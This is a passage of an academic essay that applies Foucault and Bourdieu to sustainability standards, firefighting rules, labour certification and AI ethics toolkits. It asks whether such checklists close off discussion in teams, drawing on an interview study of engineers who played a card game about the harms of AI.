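Some of Foucault's remarks invite this criticism, particularly his claim that power "produces reality". But in these two works, he describes many of the institutions and practices that support categories. He says that the search for truth depends on schools, publishers, libraries and laboratories, and that access to education follows the lines of social conflict. He also describes separate rules about who is qualified to speak. His chapter on training describes many buildings, registers and timetables. Bourdieu criticizes only "certain" analyses, which he doesn't identify, and his criticism would be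 exaggerated if applied to these two works.

Foucault and Bourdieu differ more clearly over how much the speaker matters. According to Foucault, medieval scholars judged a scientific statement partly by who had made it, but this has mattered less and less since the seventeenth century. In his account, a discipline's methods are now open to "whoever wishes, or whoever is able" to use them. Bourdieu would probably say that "whoever is able" hides most of the problem, since both ability and its recognition depend on a person's place in society.

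Comparing Mendel with Schleiden can't show whether biologists overlooked Mendel's paper because of what it said or because they had no reason to pay attention to him. The two men differed in both standing and subject. Schleiden was a prominent botanist who made a mistake about a familiar subject, while Mendel was a monk who wrote about an unfamiliar one in the journal of a local society.

### A comparison that would separate them

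An experimenter could test the effects of the speaker's standing and the checklist's categories separately. She would first give similar teams the same checklist and have someone raise the same concern in each, a senior researcher in half the teams and a contractor in the other half. Then she would keep the speaker the same and include the concern on the checklist for only half the teams. In each case, she would record whether the team discussed the concern on its merits and whether it changed its decision.

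The most informative cases are a contractor who raises a listed concern and a senior researcher who raises an unlisted one. Suppose the experimenter observes fifty meetings of each kind. If teams discuss the contractor's concern in forty and the senior researcher's in ten, the checklist's categories matter more than the speaker's standing, as Foucault's account suggests. If the numbers are reversed, Bourdieu's account fits better. If both are twenty-five, the two influences may be equally strong, or neither may matter. To tell which, she would also need meetings in which the senior researcher's concern is listed and the contractor's isn't. She should include some teams with no checklist, to see how much seniority counts without one.

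The experiment would miss some of what Bourdieu and Foucault describe. A contractor who has agreed to raise a concern can't show how many others would have kept quiet. And one meeting is too short to reveal habits of thought that take years of training to form.

The result might also support both Bourdieu and Foucault. The senior researcher could persuade the team to add her concern to the checklist, which a contractor would probably find harder to do. That would support Bourdieu. But if contractors could then raise the same concern and get a proper answer, Foucault would also be right about the power of the category.

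## How standards end discussion inside organisations

Companies adopted sustainability standards, which are voluntary rules about how an organisation should treat workers and the environment, long before AI ethics checklists existed. Research on these standards shows in more detail how a written rule might narrow discussion at work. *Discursive Closure and Discursive Openings in Sustainability* (2015) starts from the common complaint that "sustainability" means too many things. Managers and researchers often want a single definition they can measure. The essay defends the vagueness because people who are unsure what a word covers have a reason to keep asking. A fixed definition may cause a company to miss problems that its writers did not foresee.

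A longer article from 2017 developed this argument and described three sources of closure in sustainability standards: closure by the past, by design and by routinization. The argument is conceptual and draws on earlier research and examples. The article doesn't compare how people in any company talked before and after it adopted a standard.

### Three sources of closure

Closure by the past occurs when the effort to keep an old promise leaves little room to discuss new concerns. When a company signs up to a standard, campaigners and researchers look for gaps between the standard and what the company does, and may accuse it of greenwashing if they find one. Managers therefore put a lot of effort into showing that they have kept their word. But the promise reflects what people were worried about when they wrote the standard. Suppose a drinks company committed itself ten years ago to using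 less plastic. Its sustainability staff may spend most of the year collecting figures on plastic, and have little time for an employee who thinks the bottling plant is draining the local river.

This is plausible, but holding companies to old promises can also start discussions. A campaigner who shows that the company has broken its word on plastic will cause an argument. A company that had never promised anything might discuss the river even less.

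A standard's design can close discussion by setting detailed requirements. Under a certification standard, an organisation receives a certificate if it passes an outside audit. The Forest Stewardship Council, for example, specifies what percentages of different types of wood a product may contain. To pass, a company writes manuals that tell staff how to handle predefined situations. Companies must all report the same things in the same way because outsiders want to compare them with each other and over time. A good result also improves a company's image, which gives managers a reason to follow the requirements to the letter.

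The article also counts ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, among the detailed standards, but it fits that description only partly. Under ISO 14001, a company must set environmental objectives and keep a documented system for pursuing them, but it chooses the objectives itself, and its staff could argue about them every year. The certificate may still discourage such arguments, because a manager can answer a worried employee by pointing to it. According to the article, closure moves responsibility from the company to the standard, so that people say, "It is not our fault. We are complying with the standard."

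Routine can end discussion even when a standard contains almost no detail. The UN Global Compact is a set of ten broad principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, which companies sign voluntarily. To remain members, they must report regularly on their progress. The Compact doesn't specify what a report should look like, so a manager writing the first one will probably borrow another company's format and reuse it the next year. After several years, the company collects whatever data the format needs, and new employees learn it as the way to report on human rights. People also tend to protect such routines, because a familiar procedure spares them awkward questions. The company then discusses only a small part of what the still broad principles could mean.

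The article's main figure for this comes from a survey in which 67 per cent of the Compact's signatories had drawn on its anti-corruption principle when developing their own codes of conduct. This shows that broad principles often become company rules, but not that anyone stopped discussing corruption, since writing a code can take months of argument.

The Compact's principle on child labour is a better illustration. A company may forbid its suppliers to employ children and move its orders elsewhere if they do, and it can then report that it has complied. This may leave the families poorer and the children even less likely to go to school. Somebody at the company could reasonably have suggested helping the families instead, but once the company has a ban to report, it has less reason to consider the suggestion.

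### Ten orders and eighteen warnings

The US Forest Service kept its safety rules even after its firefighters asked for a culture that put thinking above obeying. The rules show how these sources can combine, and Thackaberry's history of them helps to explain why they were so hard to question.

In 1949, when there were no standard safety rules, thirteen firefighters died at Mann Gulch in Montana. A task force later studied eight fatal fires and concluded that firefighters forget what they know in an emergency. In 1957 it proposed military-style orders for them to memorise, hoping that loyalty to their unit would help them remember under stress. These developed into the Ten Standard Fire Orders, which include "Stay alert, keep calm, think clearly". The agency gradually added the Eighteen Watchout Situations, warnings about dangers such as digging a fireline downhill towards a fire or taking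 a nap near one.

The lists began as an aid to memory, but numbering the items also made it easy to count failures. After the deaths on Storm King Mountain in 1994, investigators reported that the crews had disregarded twelve of the eighteen warnings and compromised eight of the orders. Newspapers repeated the numbers, and many people thought the agency was blaming the dead. Some of the warnings, such as the weather getting hotter and drier, are odd grounds for blaming anyone.

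The count is also weak evidence about why the firefighters died. Investigators examine the fires that go wrong, so they don't learn how often crews compromise eight orders and come home safely. In a later survey, 23 per cent of firefighters said people ignored the orders often or very often. If they were right, crews probably broke the orders many times on fires where nobody was hurt.

One of the investigators, Ted Putnam, reopened the discussion. He refused to sign the official report, partly because he thought its 45-day deadline was arbitrary. In 1995 he argued that the usual inquiries revealed little about how people behave on a fireline, and that the agency should teach firefighters to make good decisions under stress. Others thought he meant organisational culture, and the agency commissioned its own study. The consultants interviewed 300 firefighters and sent a questionnaire to 1,400,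 half of whom replied.

For once, firefighters could talk about the rules without anyone trying to establish who had broken them. The word "culture" also let them criticise how managers used the orders without claiming that any particular order was bad advice. Some of this reached the consultants' final report, which noted that a firefighter might have to remember and apply up to 156 pieces of information at once. The report suggested that an order could mean "do this unless you have darned good reason not to", provided the firefighter was ready to defend the exception.

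The discussion closed again for several reasons. The consultants asked firefighters to identify problems and rate solutions in the same survey, which saved time but relied on the assumption that each problem would have its own remedy. They then had to produce a plan, which came to contain 227 strategies. The firefighters had asked the agency to choose between two ways of managing safety, thinking and obeying, but the plan made them separate goals, so the agency didn't have to choose.

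In their second report, the consultants also defended the orders by saying that "their lessons have come at a high price". The agency had written its rules after firefighters died, and speakers at memorials had promised that survivors would follow those rules. Thackaberry counts this appeal as legitimation. A firefighter who asked whether memorised orders were the best way to apply those lessons could easily have seemed disrespectful.

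In July 2001, four more firefighters died in the Thirtymile Fire in Washington State. Investigators found that the crew had broken all ten orders. They also treated the warnings as rules the crew had broken, although the consultants had said they were only warnings. A Forest Service training presentation about the fire ended by calling the orders "firm rules of engagement".

Bourdieu's theory predicts that people will start to dispute an official code after a crisis. The deaths in 1994 had that effect, at least for a few years, but the agency responded to the deaths in 2001 by insisting on the orders more firmly, so a crisis can apparently do either. The argument grew louder outside the agency, where relatives of the dead objected to the investigators' findings and a senator complained that the agency had never carried out the ideas in its own study. The agency could leave a question out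 of its plan but couldn't stop outsiders from asking it.

The orders may have saved many lives, and none of this proves that they were a mistake. Thackaberry studied documents and news reports and did not compare death rates. If the agency had examined whether the orders saved lives and kept the list because it worked, this would have been an ordinary decision, but the agency's study did not examine this.

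### A labour standard that opens and closes discussion

SA 8000 is a certification standard for working conditions. It covers nine subjects, including child labour, health and safety, working hours and pay. Esser and Rasche (2007), in *Managing for Compliance and Integrity in Practice*, found that it had both "option-excluding and discourse-opening moments", although a detailed standard with outside auditors would seem designed to close discussion. They thought it could combine compliance with an approach based on values and discussion.

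Such a standard is often meant to exclude options. A factory that wants the certificate can't use forced labour, and few people would want to keep that option open. In *Globalisierung und Multinationale Unternehmen*, a lecture at the University of Zurich, Scherer (2015) says the independent audit can open discussion for everyone involved. For instance, a machinist might tell a visiting auditor about unpaid overtime she wouldn't mention to her supervisor.

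Scherer also lists several drawbacks, including that suppliers experience certification as compulsory, because they may lose a customer if they refuse. The same standard may therefore be more open to discussion for some people than for others. A clothing brand can discuss with campaigners what counts as a decent working week, while the factory that sews its shirts mostly wants to know what it must do to pass. *Discourse Ethics and Social Accountability* (2007) uses Habermas's ideas about fair discussion to propose an extended version of SA 8000 that would correct some of its faults. But a supplier afraid of losing an order will probably be careful about what it says under any version.

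Scherer also criticises SA 8000 for assessing how a company makes its product but not the product itself. A cigarette factory could presumably qualify if it treated its workers well. Critics make a similar complaint about AI ethics guidance.

A standard may also end discussion of the concerns it lists. In August 2012, a certification company issued an SA 8000 certificate to Ali Enterprises, a textile factory in Pakistan. Three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 workers. Health and safety was one of the standard's nine subjects. Whatever the factory's customers asked about fire exits, a buyer who has seen a recent certificate has less reason to ask about them.

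### How general the pattern is

In *A World of Standards but not a Standard World*, Timmermans and Epstein (2010) reviewed sociological research on standards for everything from railway tracks to school tests, and found some support for the idea of closure. Standards often start in open negotiation, but people later stop noticing them and treat them as part of how the world works, which is close to what Bourdieu meant by doxa. By then, the standards are expensive and slow to change. Timmermans and Epstein add that every standard favours some values or people over others.

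They also give good reasons not to expect the same result everywhere. "Countless standards do nothing," they write, and very few work as their designers intended. No rule can describe all the work it requires, so people have to interpret it, adjust it and sometimes work around it. Standards that allow for this often work better than rigid ones, although too much freedom can ruin them. For example, programmers produced so many versions of the UNIX operating system that it lost its promise of letting different computers work together.

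These adjustments make a standard less uniform, but they don't necessarily keep discussion open. An engineer who thinks a question on a form is silly can type "not applicable" and carry on without her colleagues learning of her objection. A researcher who found that a team often departed from its checklist would still need to know whether anyone had talked about why.

Some standards give more people a say. In the early 2000s, health activists in South Africa wanted to provide HIV drugs to patients whom others considered too uneducated to take them reliably. Together with doctors, they standardised the treatment by reducing the necessary knowledge to simple instructions that nurses and patients could use themselves, and by handing out pillboxes labelled with the days of the week. This gave ordinary people more control over the treatment.

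People can also force a settled standard back into dispute. By the 1980s, American health advocates were objecting that medical researchers treated a white, middle-aged man as the standard human being. They won rules requiring researchers to include women, ethnic minorities and other groups, and to compare results between them. These rules introduced their own standard categories, such as women and Asian Americans. As in the Forest Service, people who had objected to a standard ended up with a revised one, but unlike the firefighters, the health advocates got much of what they wanted.

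Timmermans and Epstein conclude that a standard's effects depend on the particular standard and the circumstances of its use. They advise sociologists to study specific cases and avoid sweeping claims. So the examples from forests and factories make it plausible that standards end discussion in AI teams, but they don't show how often this happens.

### What routine may do to open principles

The account of the Global Compact suggests a prediction for AI ethics. Even open-ended principles should narrow once reporting on them becomes routine.

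Suppose a company asks every team to write a page each year on how its system respects human dignity. In the first year, the answers vary widely. A team that makes software for warehouses asks whether it should be timing workers' toilet breaks at all. The ethics office has two hundred pages to read, so it circulates a template based on the clearest answers, with sections on consent, privacy and complaints. By the fourth year, most teams copy their previous answers and change the date. The company still asks the same broad question, but no one now raises the issue of timing toilet breaks.

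To test the prediction, a researcher could collect several years of reports, count the distinct concerns in each and measure how much text teams had reused. She should also observe meetings, since a team may debate vigorously and still write repetitive reports. Repetition alone wouldn't confirm the prediction, because a team whose product hasn't changed may have nothing new to say. Comparing the reports and meetings from before and after the product acquired a new use or a new kind of customer would be more revealing. If neither changed, routine would be a likely explanation.

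The researcher would also need teams that had the same principles but no duty to report. If their discussions narrowed just as quickly, the cause might be boredom or lack of time. The prediction would also be wrong if reporting teams kept raising new concerns at the same rate after several rounds.

On Foucault's account, a checklist should increase argument about the topics it lists, but routine should eventually reduce argument about those topics too. Both could happen in the same team at different times. A new checklist might start a dispute about fairness metrics, and everyone might later settle on one and stop discussing it. A researcher who visited in the first few months would see only the dispute. The Forest Service had used its orders for nearly forty years before the Storm King investigators counted the breaches, and most AI ethics checklists are much younger than that.

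## What AI ethics toolkits allow a team to ask

Foucault's predictions are about what people say in meetings, but a team that uses a toolkit starts from a document. The people who wrote it have already decided which concerns to describe and who should deal with them. Reading such documents can show which questions a team would have to think of for itself, but not whether anyone kept quiet.

### Choosing 27 toolkits from 57

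In May and June 2021, Richmond Wong, Michael Madaio and Nick Merrill collected toolkits for *Seeing Like a Toolkit*. They followed references in research papers and searched Google as an engineer might, with phrases such as "AI fairness toolkit". They found 57 candidates and dropped 30. Nine were for classrooms or for systems other than AI, and another nine seemed to have few users or were mainly academic papers. Eleven offered only information or professional education, or were too hard to access, and one wasn't in English.

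The researchers wanted variety, so they tended to leave out toolkits that largely repeated others. The remaining 27 toolkits are therefore not a representative sample. If anything, choosing for variety should have made unusual questions easier to find.

Technology companies helped to write 16 toolkits, universities and non-profit organisations each helped to write six, and an individual tech worker wrote one. Eleven toolkits included open-source code, but only two were checklists. These were Deon, which lets a programmer generate an ethics checklist by typing a command, and Stanford's Digital Impact Toolkit, for civil society organisations. NLP CheckList, despite its name, is testing software. The survey is therefore better evidence about software, worksheets and cards than about checklists in the narrow sense.

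Wong and colleagues first recorded each toolkit's authorship, audience and goals, and the stages of machine learning it mentioned. Then they looked at the language it used for ethics, the work it required, and how it described users, other people affected and the organisation where people would use it. Each researcher read a third of the toolkits closely and copied relevant passages onto notes on an online whiteboard. All three then grouped the notes into themes.

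This method is sensible for finding patterns but poor for counting how often they occur, and the researchers report most of their findings as "many" or "few". They also acknowledge that they looked for gaps between companies' ethical rhetoric and practice because they already knew of some. They did not systematically record whether each toolkit gave a team a way to decide against building something.

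### Harms, risks and the people who do the work

Toolkit writers give different reasons for caring about ethics. Fairlearn's developers describe unfairness as harm to people. The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit, which is for governments, calls itself a "risk management framework", and the company integrate.ai recommends giving risk professionals incentives to pursue "quick business wins". This choice of words affects whose complaint matters. If a bank's model wrongly refuses a woman a loan, she has been harmed even if she never finds out, but she is a risk to the bank only if she might sue or talk to a newspaper.

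The toolkits give engineers and data scientists fairly precise tasks, such as running statistical tests. Many also recommend consulting people outside the company, but few include guidance on how to find these people or what to do if they object. Outsiders mostly supply information and have no power over the design. Exceptions include the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which is for community groups.

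Many toolkit writers seem to expect that an engineer who reflects on her work, or discusses it with her team, will be able to change the product. The design company IDEO, for example, tells teams that anyone should be able to raise a "Pause flag" if a concept or feature doesn't feel "human-centered". A concept can be a whole product, so the flag could start the discussion that critics think toolkits prevent. But it doesn't help an engineer whose manager wants to carry on. Only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, included resources for organising at work.

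Toolkits also differ in how final their answers sound. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, produces a report that rates a model as fair if it passes every fairness metric. IBM warns in its documentation for AI Fairness 360 that the toolkit's metrics "do not capture the full scope of fairness". Engineers who read this warning have a reason to keep asking questions, but some may not read it.

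Wong and colleagues suggest that practitioners may not regard a problem as a legitimate ethical issue if their toolkit leaves it out. The survey can't test this, because the researchers read the toolkits but didn't observe anyone using them.

### A hiring tool that passes

One of the 27 toolkits, Audit AI, turns a concern about discrimination into a calculation. The hiring-software company Pymetrics developed it to detect discriminatory patterns in data and predictions. Its documentation cites the 1978 US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, regulators generally treat a hiring test as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

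Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool picks 60 of the men and 45 of the women for interview. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, so the tool fails. If it picks 48 women, the ratio is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80, and it passes. There are other ways to pass:

| What the engineers do | Men picked (of 100) | Women picked (of 100) | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
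| Leave the tool alone | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | Fails |
| Pick three more women | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | Passes |
| Reject four more men | 56 | 45 | 0.80 | Passes |
| Toss a coin for each applicant | about 50 | about 50 | usually above 0.80 | Probably passes |

A team could improve the ratio by rejecting four more men, but that wouldn't get any woman an interview. It could also do so by tossing a coin, but few people would want to hire that way. The ratio alone doesn't show whether a team has used one of these methods or a better one.

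Now suppose the tool scores applicants on how they play a computer game, and one of them objects that nobody should lose a job over a game. The calculation uses only the numbers of men and women who applied and how many of each the tool picked. Whether she is right doesn't depend on those numbers. If the company agreed with her and scrapped the tool, there would be no ratio to calculate. In Foucault's terms, her objection isn't "within the true" for this calculation.

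Under the law, an employer whose test fails the four-fifths rule can still defend it as relevant to the job, so a court may have to consider what the test measures. An engineer who sees a ratio of 0.80 on her screen can also ask what the test measures, but she has to think of the question herself.

Meanwhile, the team can argue at length about the calculation. Audit AI also uses tests of statistical significance, which estimate how easily chance could have produced a difference. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the tool picks 60 per cent of the men and 48 per cent of the women, the ratio is still 0.80. But a significance test would flag the tool, because a gap of 1,200 people is far too large to be due to chance. The engineers might spend a week deciding which result to trust and never discuss the computer game.

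### A fair way to kill people

The satire *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes the same point with more than one principle. It describes an imaginary company whose algorithm finds people over 60 with few friends and sends drones to collect them for processing into slurry for food. An audit of 900 photographs shows that the algorithm is biased, selecting 44.6 per cent of the white men who are not transgender but only 1.1 per cent of the white non-binary people.

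The company's engineers add data on 3,000 more people, and the rates for all groups end up between 41.2 and 56.9 per cent. The rate for those white men is still 44.6 per cent, so the engineers have made the system fairer by selecting more people from every other group.

The improved system would still fail a four-fifths test if escaping the drones counted as the good outcome. The escape rate is 58.8 per cent in the group with the highest rate and 43.1 per cent in the group with the lowest, a ratio of 0.73. A conscientious team would therefore have more work to do, and could finish it without discussing whether to stop the project.

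The company also becomes accountable and transparent. A drone gives each person ten seconds to contest the decision and lists the factors behind it, such as how many Christmas cards they received from relatives. Relatives then have 30 days to appeal, and if they win, the company offers them another elderly person at a discount.

Keyes and colleagues point out that this approach treats moral problems as faults in the data or in how a company deploys its system. One could reply that the fault lies in their weak version of accountability. They define an accountable system as one that is "answerable to the people subject to them", and ten seconds with a drone falls well short of that. A stronger version, in which the people affected could refuse the whole scheme, would have allowed the question of whether it should exist. So the satire is most damaging to principles that a company can interpret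 for itself. That is still a serious problem, because a company can more easily build an appeals form than give people a veto.

### Business decisions and the option of not building

The documents from which toolkits developed had some of the same gaps. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark used frame analysis, which examines what a text emphasises and what it leaves out. They studied seven sets of public statements about ethical AI, issued between December 2015 and May 2018. The organisations behind the statements included OpenAI, the police-equipment company Axon, and the Partnership on AI, whose members included Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

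They found that the drafters scrutinised design decisions but never gave business decisions the same attention. The drafters of the Montreal Declaration, for example, asked about the concentration of power and wealth in a few AI companies, but the principle they derived from this question was about developing AI that promotes justice and reduces discrimination. This resembles what happened to the firefighters, whose objection to a list of rules became a plan for a better list. The Declaration is stronger evidence than a simple omission would be, because its drafters included the wider question in the document but left it out of the principle.

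Greene and colleagues also argue that the statements presented "better building" as the only ethical path and never offered "not building" as an alternative. Their own examples suggest that this is slightly too strong. The drafters of the Toronto Declaration, who included Amnesty International, said that companies "should consider not deploying" a system if the risk of discrimination was too high. The Partnership's members promised to oppose technologies that would violate human rights. Still, the drafters treated doing something new as a duty and not doing something as a suggestion, if they mentioned it at all.

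Executives can also limit debate without a document. Axon's chief executive said it would be "both naive and counterproductive" to say that the police shouldn't have the new technologies, and made clear that the company's ethics board had no veto. Its members would have known what was open for discussion even without written principles.

The sociologist Bianca Prietl found a similar omission in a later set of documents. In *Warum Ethikstandards nicht alles sind* ("Why ethics standards are not everything", 2021), she analysed 16 guidelines and standards from an inventory that had 160 entries in the summer of 2020, chosen to differ in publisher, geographical scope and how binding they were. She argues that these documents address a lone individual who is free to act well, treat harms as isolated faults that experts can repair, and usually reduce equality to treating everyone the same. They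 don't include the option of arguing politically about which technologies people want and what for.

Prietl illustrates what this misses with an algorithm at the Austrian employment service. It predicts how likely jobseekers are to find work and sorts them into three groups, which get different access to support. Mothers and older people have had more trouble finding jobs in the past, so the algorithm tends to rate their chances lower. An engineer could make the predictions more accurate, but that wouldn't settle whether the state should ration help this way.

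Prietl concludes that the guidelines essentially preserve existing power, but 16 documents can't establish that. She acknowledges that researchers disagree about how much guidelines influence developers. She also began with Foucault's idea that such texts shape what people can say and think, so her conclusion isn't an independent test of it. Her reading is most useful as a list of missing questions to look for in a team's meetings.

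### Toolkits with other categories

If a toolkit's categories limit what a team can ask, different categories should let it ask different questions. Tomasz Hollanek's *The ethico-politics of design toolkits* examines several alternatives to the usual toolkits. They draw on feminist theory, posthumanism (which questions putting humans at the centre of everything) and critical design (which uses designed objects to provoke questions). According to Hollanek, their creators recognise that ethics can't become a box-ticking exercise for engineers and shouldn't be separated from politics.

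Other toolkits take a similar approach. Superrr Lab's *Feminist Tech Card Deck* accompanies 12 principles, which range from a person's inner life to the whole world, and six essays that imagine more just technological futures. Activists and policymakers helped draft the principles. The *Intersectional AI Toolkit* collects code resources and zines (small self-published magazines) for artists and activists as well as engineers. It draws on queer, anti-racist, anti-ableist and feminist communities, and its creators hope code can move people towards "care and repair".

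Suppose a hiring tool marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment. A team with a fairness metric would compare selection rates for men and women and perhaps adjust the scores, while a team that had read about care ethics might ask why looking after a sick parent should count against anybody. Someone might also ask what else the company was measuring and whether it should stop. These questions are about the criterion and the tool, and equal selection rates wouldn't answer them.

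Different categories do allow different questions in principle, but it is harder to say whether they change what happens in a meeting. People who choose a feminist card deck probably wanted that kind of conversation already, so a researcher would have to hand out the decks at random to learn what effect the cards had. The cards may also leave questions out, so a team could have an excellent discussion about power and never check whether its model makes more mistakes about older women. Hollanek suggests that teams draw on many kinds of toolkit, and warns against overstating the toolkits' power to transform anything.

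### Larger catalogues since 2025

All of these documents except some of the alternative toolkits date from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and many more tools have appeared since. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) analysed a catalogue kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which contained 938 tools by July 2025. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness (whether a system keeps working under difficult conditions). Few tools addressed security or whether people can understand a model's decisions, and very few addressed environmental damage. Among procedural tools, the group that includes checklists, the most common aims were transparency, fairness and privacy.

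The catalogue also included 24 trust marks, which are labels or certificates for AI systems that meet certain criteria. They applied most often when a company was testing a finished system or already running it, and much less often during planning and design. This matters for the question of whether to build something, because a company loses the least money by abandoning a product before making it. By the time an auditor examines the finished product, the company has spent the money and perhaps found customers.

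Papademas and colleagues used the OECD's labels without recoding the tools, so a tool labelled "fairness" may also contain questions about many other subjects. They sort tools by aims such as transparency and privacy, and none of the aims they discuss is deciding whether a system should exist. A toolkit devoted to that decision would have to be listed under another aim, so a count of tools by aim would not reveal it.

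Reviews that cover newer models have much the same emphasis. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) sorts tools by who uses them and at what stage. Its examples for organisations that deploy AI include FairPy, which checks datasets for bias, and the Language Interpretability Tool, which helps people inspect a language model's errors. But they also include a framework for corporate digital responsibility, so they aren't purely technical.

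*Who is Responsible?* (2025) surveys guidance for generative AI. It links performance measures to specific benchmarks and audit toolkits so that practitioners can assemble evidence for whoever oversees them. It deals only briefly with agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It cites figures suggesting that 74 per cent of organisations use generative AI but only 26 per cent have a comprehensive strategy for using it responsibly. If those figures are roughly right, many teams have no official checklist to narrow their discussions, and a researcher could compare them with teams that do.

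*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) adapts the slurry satire to language models. It makes fun of pluralistic alignment, the effort to have models reflect the differing values of many communities. Its fictional company lets each community choose the values by which a model selects victims, and counts it as progress when the victims match local preferences. A satisfied resident says, "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill". The satire is a fair warning about preference surveys that leave out the option of refusal. Hong and colleagues explain in a footnote that they don't regard all alignment work as evil. They object to treating the design of values as a purely technical problem when the resulting system can still do harm.

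*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and found that toolkits and guidelines had become more widely adopted but often didn't suit a team's particular product, industry or way of working. This offers a less sinister explanation for why some questions are missing. Someone who writes a toolkit for every kind of product can't foresee that a medical chatbot might flatter its patients. A poor fit might even keep discussion open, if the team has to work out for itself how the toolkit applies to its product.

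Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know a good deal about what practitioners say about their tools, but very little about what they would have said without using them.

### How Foucault's predictions fare

The toolkits' contents best support Foucault's prediction that a checklist will give people more to say about the topics it lists. Fairness now has its own software, metrics and disputes. Google's What-If Tool lets users compare several definitions of fairness and see the trade-offs of each. But the toolkits may result from these disputes as much as they cause them. Papademas and colleagues suggest that developers make tools for whatever is easiest to measure or most in demand, and that public and regulatory pressure over bias encouraged the fairness tools. There may be few tools for environmental damage because few customers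 ask about it.

The toolkits give weaker support to the prediction that teams will treat unlisted concerns as irrelevant. The four-fifths calculation shows how this could happen, since it can't show that the objection to the computer game is false. But a colleague would have to dismiss the objection, and another colleague might reply that it is a good one. IDEO's flag would give the second colleague an official reason to say so.

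Foucault's account also implies that a list will close discussion even when its writers mean well, and here the evidence is mixed. Human rights groups helped to write the Toronto Declaration, yet according to Greene and colleagues its drafters still assumed that companies would collect the data, which fits Foucault's account. But the only one of the 27 toolkits with resources for organising at work came from an individual tech worker, and none of the 16 that companies helped to write had any. This fits Bourdieu's view that official categories tend to suit powerful people, although a single toolkit is weak evidence for it.

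## What happens when engineering teams discuss ethics

Companies rarely let researchers listen to their teams discuss ethics. Many of the teams that Widder and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part because their work was sensitive. The researchers knew of only one earlier study of groups discussing AI ethics, which covered only fairness. They therefore asked teams to play a card game about the harms of AI, then interviewed the players about how the conversation differed from the ones they had at work.

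### Sixteen people and a pack of cards

Sixteen people from four existing groups took part. Five worked at an American multinational on AI hardware that observes and helps factory workers. Three others at the same company advised its product teams on ethics. Four did research and development for a European streaming company. The other four were activists concerned about police and prison technology in their city.

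The game, *What Could Go Wrong?*, resembles the party game Apples to Apples. The group draws a card that names a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Everyone except the round's leader then plays a card that names a type of user or an event, such as a blind user, random crashes or locusts. The group discusses what could go wrong, and the leader picks the best combination. Each group played three to eight rounds in 90 minutes. One of the researchers, Nikolas Martelaro, had helped design the game, which makes their modest conclusions about it more believable.

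Afterwards, 15 of the 16 gave individual interviews, which lasted 34 minutes on average. Most of the findings about ordinary work come from these interviews, because the researchers recorded the game but no ordinary meetings.

### Out of scope

People from the companies often spoke of scope, the limit a team places on which concerns it will discuss or act on. Someone who calls a concern out of scope doesn't have to say it is wrong or act on it. Widder and colleagues describe this as a soft way to dismiss criticism. They compare it to jurisdictional stasis, a move in classical rhetoric in which a speaker disputes whether this is the right place to settle a question.

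Foucault's account would predict such a reply, because the reply treats the concern as irrelevant rather than false. But that prediction concerned a checklist's categories, and the participants mostly attributed the limits they faced to other things.

An ethics adviser thought colleagues would see a long discussion as "a big chunk of time without a great ROI" (return on investment). At a streaming company, some engineers dismissed a concern as an edge case that would never happen. That is a prediction about the product, so a colleague could check it.

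Teams also hurried towards technical fixes. Their job was usually to examine a particular system and suggest changes to it, so they looked for problems that such changes could solve. One participant thought that harms nobody could measure were harder to address. Someone else had raised the climate impact of large language models in a big meeting, and the reply amounted to "we're being told use LLMs". Engineers probably can't reverse their employer's decision to use language models, though they can quickly make a technical change such as rebalancing a dataset.

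A participant at the streaming company said that a big enough problem became a product question rather than an ethics question. Treating it that way may well get the problem fixed, but it also suggests that people there used "ethics" for problems that didn't threaten the product.

Dividing up roles also narrowed discussion. One man on the manufacturing team said ethics wasn't his job, because a committee and one of his teammates dealt with it. Others on the team disliked this arrangement, and one called it "a huge problem". Such arrangements may be common. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) reports a survey in which around 30 per cent of respondents said they never worked with experts from fields such as ethics, sociology or law, and nearly 4 per cent said they always did.

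### Who is in the room

Participants also chose what to say based on who was listening. A member of the manufacturing team felt free to bring up strange or risky subjects during the game because "your boss isn't here". Another pointed out that nothing said in the game would affect next month's pay. During the game, a participant at the streaming company mentioned the surveillance software on staff laptops, which she wouldn't have done in front of managers. Some managers discouraged ethics work in a friendly way, presenting it as an extra burden they could spare their staff.

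Managers don't always inhibit discussion. The ethics advisers told Widder and colleagues that they could speak freely even though their own manager was playing with them. They may have been exceptional, since the company paid them to raise ethical problems.

Colleagues, as well as bosses, influenced whether people spoke up. People had told a woman on the manufacturing team that she was too negative, and she had started to voice disagreement only on the subjects she felt most strongly about. The whole team talked about privacy and fairness, but one member discussed job losses from AI only with those who seemed likely to care. At the streaming company, a participant found it hard to criticise a new technology in a large online meeting while everyone else was posting thumbs-up emojis.

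Seniority and technical background affected whose doubts seemed credible. A woman without an engineering background said that if she thought an engineer was wrong, she would remember that he had been there for 20 years and wonder whether the mistake was hers. One man noticed that a young colleague who had just joined hardly spoke. However, the study can't separate the effect of gender from that of the team, because the manufacturing team was the only group with men in it and had only one woman.

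The activists had no manager and no product to protect, but they were constrained too. One expected to feel uncomfortable among AI developers because she knew less than they did. Another would have joked around more during the game, but stayed on topic because the others were such a "critical group of people". A group can apparently restrict its own conversation without a company or a checklist.

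### What the game changed

The random cards led people to subjects they wouldn't have chosen. A participant who worked on content recommendation said it was easy to get into a rut, and that a new example helped her see gaps in her thinking. This is slight evidence of the most serious kind of closure, in which a concern no longer occurs to anyone.

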